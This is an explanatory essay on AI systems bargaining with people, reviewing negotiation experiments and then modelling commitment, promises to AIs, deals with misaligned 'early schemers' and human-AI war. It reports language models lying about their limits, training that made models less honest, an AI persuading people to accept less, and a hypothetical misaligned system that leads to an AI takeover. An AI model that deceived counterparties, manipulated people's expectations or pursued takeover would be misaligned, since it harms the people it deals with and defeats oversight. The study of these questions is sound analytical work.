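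In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins", language models given personal information about them. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was 0.20, according to the abstract in The Living Library. A correlation that low reduces the typical error by only about 2% compared with predicting the average for everyone. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without any personal information. They also tended to be more rational than the people they imitated, which would be a costly mistake in the ultimatum game.

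Prediction may be much easier once a conversation has begun. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), the language model GPT-4.1 tried to predict which option each person chose in a decision problem. It was right 13.6% of the time when it saw only the problem, 43.2% when it also had demographic facts and an instruction to answer like a human, and 86.4% when it could read the person's earlier conversation. These results come from a single problem, and the percentages match a sample of 44 people, so the study may have been small. Still, most bargaining involves conversation, and shopping agents revealed a lot about their users' budgets in four exchanges or fewer.

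None of these figures separately measures how well AI systems predict the lowest offer a particular person would accept. In the earlier example with thresholds from 10 to 50, a proposer who predicted that number correctly a third of the time or less gained nothing from the prediction.

### Bargaining directly with people

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at an elite American business school bargain by text with OpenAI's GPT-5. The students had just taken a negotiation course. In one exercise, they acted as the seller of a property and GPT-5 as the buyer, and they bargained only over the price. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus across 68 sessions.

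In half of these sessions, GPT-5 had extra software that planned tactics and tracked the student's apparent preferences. GPT-5's share was slightly higher in those sessions, but the difference could easily have been chance. So there is little sign that GPT-5 won by modelling individual students more carefully. Students were always the sellers, so part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer.

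The other exercise was a job offer with several terms to settle, such as salary and start date. A good negotiator can give way on terms that matter more to the other side and ask for something in return. Students received coaching in this technique immediately beforehand. They took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 sessions, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's 46.2%. The two exercises differed in too many ways to show whether the coaching closed the gap. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, so these results probably understate what an AI negotiator could do now.

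*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI in the same game without having them play each other. In the human games, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players knew what each colour was worth to them but not to the others. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains from trade, and groups of language models from 2024 achieved up to 62%.

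Groups of "Bayesian agents", programs written for this game, achieved up to 80%. A Bayesian agent starts with every value the chips might have for its opponents. Whenever an opponent accepts or refuses a trade, the agent rules out the values that don't fit, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The other players often refused its proposals, but the groups still did best overall.

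This simple form of threshold reading assumes that opponents accept any trade that benefits them, which is safer to assume about copies of the same program than about people. The percentages also measure each group's total gain, so they don't show which kind of player would out-bargain another.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then had Claude agents trade for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that each employee had $100 to spend and no further say once bargaining began. The agents traded in four parallel markets, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest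 model.

Anthropic compared prices for the same items across markets and estimated that Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought one for $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

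People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets but didn't know how the markets differed. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred Opus's results, which could be chance. The group is too small to show that nobody noticed, but these people could compare their results side by side, which ordinary customers can't do.

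Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard sold their items for about $6 more, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. After allowing for this, the instruction made no significant difference to what sellers received. Buyers who gave this instruction did not pay less either.

Project Deal measures the value of a better agent when agents bargain with each other. It doesn't show how well an agent would do against a person, and Anthropic did not test whether Opus predicted the other side's limits more accurately. Opus may have got better prices simply by asking for more. It opened the bidding for a lab-grown ruby at $60 and got $65, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35.

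### Does a more capable model take more?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much customers wanted a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The companies' strongest models achieved 98.9% of the highest possible total profit, compared with 91% for their weakest. The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

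The split of the profit depended more on which company had made the models than on how capable they were. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers took an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Among models from the same company, the more capable one usually took more, as in Project Deal. But greater capability did not guarantee a larger share or a more even split. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% as a seller against the other companies' strongest models.

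The biggest influence on the split was how patient the researchers told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation. Both agents knew these settings, whereas in Project Deal the instruction to bargain hard was private. This fits the commitment result, since firmness helps only if the other side knows about it, but the experiments differ in many other ways.

### When knowing the other side's limit doesn't help

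Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, measured prediction and bargaining separately. Thirteen language models bargained over a price with a simulated opponent whose reservation value, urgency and attitude were hidden, and reported their estimates of all three as they negotiated. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates but came ninth in bargaining, with 60% of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 69%. The leading models' estimates did not improve over ten rounds, even as they saw more of the opponent's behaviour.

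The researchers then gave some models the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, based on everything the opponent had done so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-ideal strategy. Telling it the actual traits closed the whole gap. So the model could use the traits when it knew them for certain, but it could barely use accurate probabilities, which are usually all a real predictor has.

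Even knowing the other side's reservation value for certain can leave a bargainer worse off if the opponent makes its own demands. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model bargain over groceries. Each side always knew its own reservation value, and in some trials one side also knew the other's. The table shows the average share of the surplus each side received.

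| Model | Seller, when neither knows | Seller, when only the seller knows | Buyer, when neither knows | Buyer, when only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

Knowing the other side's limit made the models do worse in all ten comparisons. Miceli-Barone and his co-authors explain that the uninformed side made ambitious demands and the informed side gave way to them. For example, a buyer who knew only that a seller's limit for a bag of rice was between $1.20 and $2.10 could bid near the bottom of that range. The uninformed side could understand every offer and threat, and the informed side could have held out, so this differs from the protection that Schelling thought ignorance could offer.

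*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in car negotiations with ten terms to settle. Some models received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and their written reasoning showed that they understood it early on. Yet when only the seller had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had one. Sellers used the list to accommodate the buyer without getting enough in return. The final price depended more on the first price mentioned than on what the terms were worth to each side.

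### Training a model to take more

This weakness may not last, because companies can train models to bargain for profit. Miceli-Barone and his co-authors used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it according to the share of the surplus it won. During training, the model knew the other side's limit, but the other side didn't know the model's.

Training a buyer this way lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus. Training a seller raised it by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the method. With the more effective method, the average price was above the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money on average by agreeing. The trained buyer also gained more than twice as much when only it knew the other side's limit as when neither side knew the other's. It had trained with this one-sided knowledge, but the result shows that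 even a small model can learn to exploit it.

Trained models also became less honest. A judging model scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). Before training, the informed models in the main experiment scored between 1.0 and 1.3, usually because they said misleading things or withheld information. Training lowered the small model's score by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, although nobody had rewarded it for lying.

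*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studied how a seller can discover a buyer's limit during a negotiation. In 15,000 negotiations between five models, the most successful sellers opened far above their costs and lowered the price gradually. Buyers paid less if they held out, since conceding quickly revealed a willingness to pay more. The buyers who conceded most readily also completed the fewest deals.

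The researchers then trained small models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but caused more deals to fail. Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered many of those deals but lost some of the gains. The reward for walking away from a bad deal was no higher than the reward for accepting it, so this trade-off may reflect the training method more than a limit on what models can do.

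### Who knows that they are losing?

Someone who doesn't know that a predictor is reading their threshold has no reason to raise it. Project Deal suggests that people can get worse terms without realizing it, though its participants failed to notice that they had a weaker agent, not that they faced an accurate predictor. Accurate prediction would probably be even harder to notice. A buyer who would pay at most $65 for a bike, and pays $65, sees only a price they were willing to accept, and nothing in the deal reveals that they could have paid less.

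Knowing about the AI doesn't make an extreme threshold wise either. In the earlier example where unread responders were offered 40, a secret threshold of 99 was worthwhile only if the proposer could read it more than 40% of the time. There is no good evidence that today's models can read an unstated threshold that reliably. Telling the model what you will accept would be safer. In Miceli-Barone's experiment, models that didn't know the other side's limit tended to believe what the other side told them. If they treat people the same way, a convincing bluff might work as well as a real commitment, though it wouldn't against an accurate predictor.

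The AI also has to change its offer when it learns that you might refuse. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten language models divide money in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. Only five offered more when refusal was possible. Some of the other five may have been generous already, but a model that ignores the possibility of refusal won't raise its offer to meet a high acceptance threshold, and both sides will end up with nothing.

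Finally, you need to know how much the AI can give up, or you may demand too much or too little. Models often mislead people about this when price is the only term to settle. In negotiations between models, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied 23% of the time when there were several terms and 50% of the time when there was only a price. In one of Miceli-Barone's trials, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 for an item offered it for $1.95 and called this a fair price, just above cost. A buyer who believed that would not know to insist on $1.30.

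## Which result would govern people bargaining with a superhuman AI?

Suppose an AI system can predict almost perfectly what a person or institution will accept, while the people it bargains with have little idea how it decides. Nobody has observed such a bargain, because current models are far from this good at inferring limits that people haven't stated. We can still estimate how it might go from the conditions that decide between the two results, and the likely result differs for a shopper, a union and someone making a promise.

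### The case for extraction

Bluffing might work against today's models, but not against a superhuman AI. You would have to actually be committed to refusing offers below your threshold, and most people have no practical way to commit themselves. Even with a ready-made penalty for backing down, most of Chen and colleagues' responders didn't fully bind themselves.

Even if someone did manage to bind themselves to a high demand, an AI that bargains with millions of people may do better to refuse it, because giving in could lead others to do the same. Suppose a million people each divide 100 units with the AI, and all of them accept 30 except you, who are bound to refuse anything under 70. If the AI gives you 70, it keeps 30 units that it would otherwise lose. But if your success leads just one other person to copy you, the AI's share from that person falls from 70 to 30, a loss of 40.

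This gives the AI a reason to commit first, for example by publishing a rule that its prices are not negotiable. Such a rule can work on you even if you predict the AI poorly, because you only need to know that it won't negotiate.

Not knowing how much the AI would concede hurts you even if you can commit to a demand and it can't. Suppose the most it could concede is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100 units. If you knew the figure, you could demand almost exactly that and get about 75 on average. If you don't, your best demand is 50, since a demand of 60 would fail a fifth of the time and average only 48. The AI therefore keeps an average of 25 units because you don't know its limit. This is the same kind of information rent that shoppers lose when a seller learns how much they would pay.

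### The case for commitment

The AI would recognize real firmness as reliably as a bluff, so if you were firm, it would have no reason to test you and risk losing the deal. You wouldn't have to sign anything or persuade it that you were firm, and a threshold you held out of pride or habit would count as much as one backed by a bet.

The argument about imitators also has two weaknesses. It assumes that other people hear about your deal, which they may not if the bargain is private. The AI also loses a lot by refusing if many people are firm. Suppose that matching a threshold of 70 would lead everyone to adopt it, leaving the AI with 30 units per person. If the AI instead refuses all such demands, it gets 70 from each person who gives in and nothing from the others. Refusing is then better for the AI only if fewer than about 57% of people would hold out regardless.

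Anger may make people hold out even when they have no device or plan for doing so. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that some problems can be solved only by people who can bind themselves to do things that will later seem unattractive. A blush may give away a lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters. Frank developed the idea in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. According to the summary by Collins (2012), *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt restrains people when they would gain by cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

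Some of the best evidence for this comes from a game in which a responder who refuses an offer loses their own share, while the proposer keeps theirs. Refusing therefore can't punish the proposer and makes the outcome more unequal. Yet *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. About as many refused when the proposer would never find out.

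Other researchers disagree. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* favours the explanation that responders refuse unfair offers because they want fair outcomes or want bad behaviour punished, not because anger overrides their preferences. *Emotions as strategic signals* objects to the game theory behind Frank's account, arguing that Frank has to rely on a version of "constrained maximization", the philosopher David Gauthier's much-criticized theory that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would be advantageous.

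The AI would pay the same amount whichever side is right, but the responder's real gain would differ. If a responder refuses anything under 30 units because a smaller share would make them feel worse than getting nothing, 30 units leaves them barely better off than no deal, as the extraction result predicts. If they refuse only because anger stops them taking money they would have been glad to have, the 30 units are a real gain.

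Either way, anger gives people only limited protection. Responders' thresholds average 27% of the money in the experiments that Schank and Miller combined, so an AI that offered each person exactly their threshold would keep nearly three-quarters. To get more, people would have to become angrier about offers they now accept. They also have to notice that an offer is unfair, which is harder for a shopper than for a responder who knows how much money is being divided.

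It isn't clear that people get as angry with machines as with other people. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* cites earlier research in which people refused unfair offers significantly less often when they believed they were playing a computer. But Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that the average acceptance threshold was about 1% higher (4.17 rather than 4.12) when ChatGPT made the offer on another participant's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States and found that people consider it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's. The AI represented a person in both newer studies, so people may have been reacting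 to someone who had left the decision to a machine.

### A single purchase

Suppose an AI-run shop is the only seller of headphones that cost it $20 and are worth $80 to you. It can charge you almost $80. You would do better with a policy of refusing to pay more than $50, but only if you would really walk away at $51 and the shop would sell to you at $50 despite the risk that other customers copy you. Most shoppers would probably buy at $51 anyway, and a large shop has good reason to take the risk of copying seriously.

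So extraction is likely unless a rival sells the same headphones for, say, $30. A ban on personalized prices, or a shopping agent that followed one policy for thousands of people, could also spare some buyers from having to hold firm on their own.

### A union or a state

A union can bind many workers to the same demand, so the employer can't isolate one who holds out. It can also publish its mandate and make its leaders answer to a vote. But the AI would predict what the members will do, which may not be what the mandate requires.

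Suppose an AI-run firm earns 100 units a week from each worker before wages, and nothing during a strike. The union demands 60 a week per worker in a 50-week contract. If the firm agrees at once, it keeps 40 a week, or 2,000 per worker over the contract. If the AI predicts that the members would accept 45 after two weeks on strike, the firm lets them strike, because it would then keep 55 a week for the remaining 48 weeks, or 2,640. If the members could hold out for 14 weeks before accepting 45, waiting would leave the firm with only 1,980, and it would do better to pay 60 immediately.

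A union with a large strike fund might therefore win its full demand without striking. Ordinary employers may need to see a strike before they believe that workers can last 14 weeks, but this AI would know beforehand. The same foresight would hurt a union whose members are less determined than their leaders claim.

A state can write its minimum terms into law, which is usually harder to abandon than a mandate. But the firm may be able to operate elsewhere. If it would earn 100 units a year in the state before paying for its licence, and 60 elsewhere, it won't pay more than 40 a year for the licence, however binding the law is. Several states could ask for more if they set the same terms together.

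Unions and states could therefore realistically benefit from the commitment result, if the firm needs them and hasn't committed first. But an AI that foresees a tough law has a reason to announce its own limit before the legislature votes. The two sides would then be racing to commit first, and the AI may be much quicker.

### A promise to pay an AI later

Prediction mostly affects who gets the surplus in the first two cases, but in the third it can determine whether there is any surplus. Suppose people ask an AI to do valuable work now and promise to give it something later, such as computing time for its own projects. If the AI expects them to break the promise, it has no reason to do the work.

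Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate the problem with a simple sale. With no trade, the buyer and the seller each get a payoff of 1. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays, each gets 3. But if the buyer doesn't pay after delivery, the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets 0. Sellers who expect this won't deliver. When both sides are people, courts solve this by making the buyer pay, so Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

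Accurate prediction could partly replace courts in enforcing agreements. Suppose the AI is the seller and delivers only if it predicts that the human buyer will pay. The table shows the buyer's average payoff under each policy, based on Salib and Goldstein's figures.

| Chance that the AI predicts correctly | Buyer who would pay | Buyer who would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 67% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
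| 90% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

A buyer does better by being the kind who pays if the AI predicts correctly more than two-thirds of the time. With perfect prediction, both sides get 3 instead of 1, so the buyer gains by being predictable and the AI gains by predicting. This resembles Newcomb's problem because the buyer would still be better off not paying once the goods have arrived. To get the higher payoff, the buyer needs a reason to pay anyway that the AI can see, such as the conscience of Frank's blusher.

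Prediction doesn't determine the price, though. If the work costs the AI 20 units and is worth 100 to people, any promised payment in between would benefit both sides. The AI could hold out for 99, or people could publicly bind themselves to pay no more than 30.

### Why an AI might not believe the promise

An AI that understands people very well, including how they keep promises, might still not know whether an offer is real. Developers control much of what their systems see and routinely test them with invented situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that an AI could reasonably suspect that an offered deal is not genuine.

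In *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025), Lukas Finnveden proposed three policies for AI companies. The first is never to deceive AI systems about deals, including by staging fake offers as experiments. The second is to choose a string of text and always tell the truth when it is present. Companies would filter the string out of ordinary users' messages so that outsiders couldn't misuse it. The third is to compensate an AI that harms its own interests by helping people, particularly if someone misled it.

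Finnveden suggests announcing these policies publicly and early. People would discuss them online, and companies would train later models on those discussions. A capable AI might recognize that so much varied discussion would be hard to fake. The announcement is a visible commitment like those Schelling described, except that the AI it is meant to convince doesn't exist yet when the company makes it.

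The AI would also have to predict the behavior of whoever is in charge when payment is due. It might see that a company's current managers sincerely intend to pay and still expect their successors to refuse. A legal right to payment could help, but *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* warns that AI systems might not trust human courts to rule against humans when it matters.

These proposals are aimed partly at misaligned AI systems, whose goals are not what their developers intended. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned system, CoCo-Q, that never tries to take over. Its developers don't discover its misalignment and get too little useful safety work from it. They later deploy a more capable misaligned system, CoCo-R, which leads to an AI takeover. A deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented the takeover by giving it a reason to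 reveal its goals. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Redwood researcher Alexa Pan says that such deals can work even if an AI has no inner experiences, as long as it responds to incentives.

People can offer an AI only a limited amount. Finnveden notes that if an AI gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, no company could repay it with anything like 80% of all future resources. Deals therefore provide little protection against an AI that is already likely to succeed at taking over.

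Salib and Goldstein think that ordinary trade could still keep the peace. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But people and AI systems could make many small, enforceable deals, and fighting would end all future ones. In their model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3, so trading is worth more after 1,667 rounds.

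That calculation treats a trade in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more rounds are needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000. Trade beats the attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per round. The model has a second equilibrium, in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. Accurate prediction would help the two sides avoid this if people really intended peace, but would make matters worse if they didn't.

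### If the AI can change what people accept

The analysis so far assumes that the AI responds to people's thresholds without trying to change them. A superhuman AI might be able to persuade people to accept less, and a high threshold gives it more reason to try. It would gain 30 units by lowering your threshold from 70 to 40, so it could spend up to 30 units on persuading you.

Experiments show that people's thresholds for refusing offers can change. In *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, people who received a series of unfair offers first refused 19% of all offers, compared with 35% for those who received fair ones first. The study had only 27 participants, but it suggests that an AI could lower people's expectations by starting with unfair offers. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* found that people can come to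 dislike unequal splits by learning what others prefer. They might learn to tolerate such splits in the same way.

Mood also affects whether people accept an offer. *Social Expectations Bias Decision-Making in Uncertain Inter-Personal Situations* cites studies in which people in bad moods refused more unfair offers. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* found that people punished someone less if they could tell that person how they felt. That experiment used a different game, but people might also be readier to accept an AI's offer if it listened sympathetically to their complaints. None of these studies tested persuasion by an AI, so they can't show how far a very capable one could push people.

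If a superhuman AI could move thresholds at will, committing to one would no longer help. The extraction result might also be too optimistic, because it assumes that people refuse deals that leave them worse off. The buyers that faced Miceli-Barone's trained seller often accepted such deals.

A commitment would therefore have to withstand argument as well as temptation. It would help to use Schelling's agent, who has no authority to concede and can't reach anyone who does, because the AI can't talk you out of a threshold if you never hear from it. But you would also miss honest information, such as proof that the AI can't meet your demand. A law might be harder to change than a person's mind, but an AI could try to persuade the legislators who can repeal it.

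### If the AI can change the alternatives

An AI could also worsen people's alternatives to a deal, for instance by buying up its competitors. A shopper who could have paid a rival $30 would then be back to paying almost $80. People can win a larger share of the surplus through commitment, but they can't use it to restore a lost alternative.

People's bargaining power also depends on having something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might remain useful even to an AI that does every job better. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines so that it can use the chips for more valuable work. People don't need those chips to live, but they do need energy, and an AI short of energy may gain more by taking their supply than by hiring them.

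Conflict is the worst alternative to a deal. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between people and AI systems would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives people between 40% and 60%. The table extends the example to an AI with a 90% chance of winning.

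| Situation | War is worth to people | War is worth to the AI | Peaceful shares for people that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| AI has a 90% chance | 8% | 72% | 8–28% |
| Same, but an AI victory also destroys half of what remains | 8% | 36% | 8–64% |

In the second row, people get only 28% even if they commit perfectly and the AI gives way completely. The AI's growing power would have left them much worse off than its ability to predict them would.

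The third row shows how people could change the AI's alternatives in return. Salib and Goldstein briefly mention a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to an AI if the AI took over. An AI that could foresee the system working would have to take it into account, so people could hold out for as much as 64%. But the system might go off by mistake, and it would not deter an AI that could disable it first.
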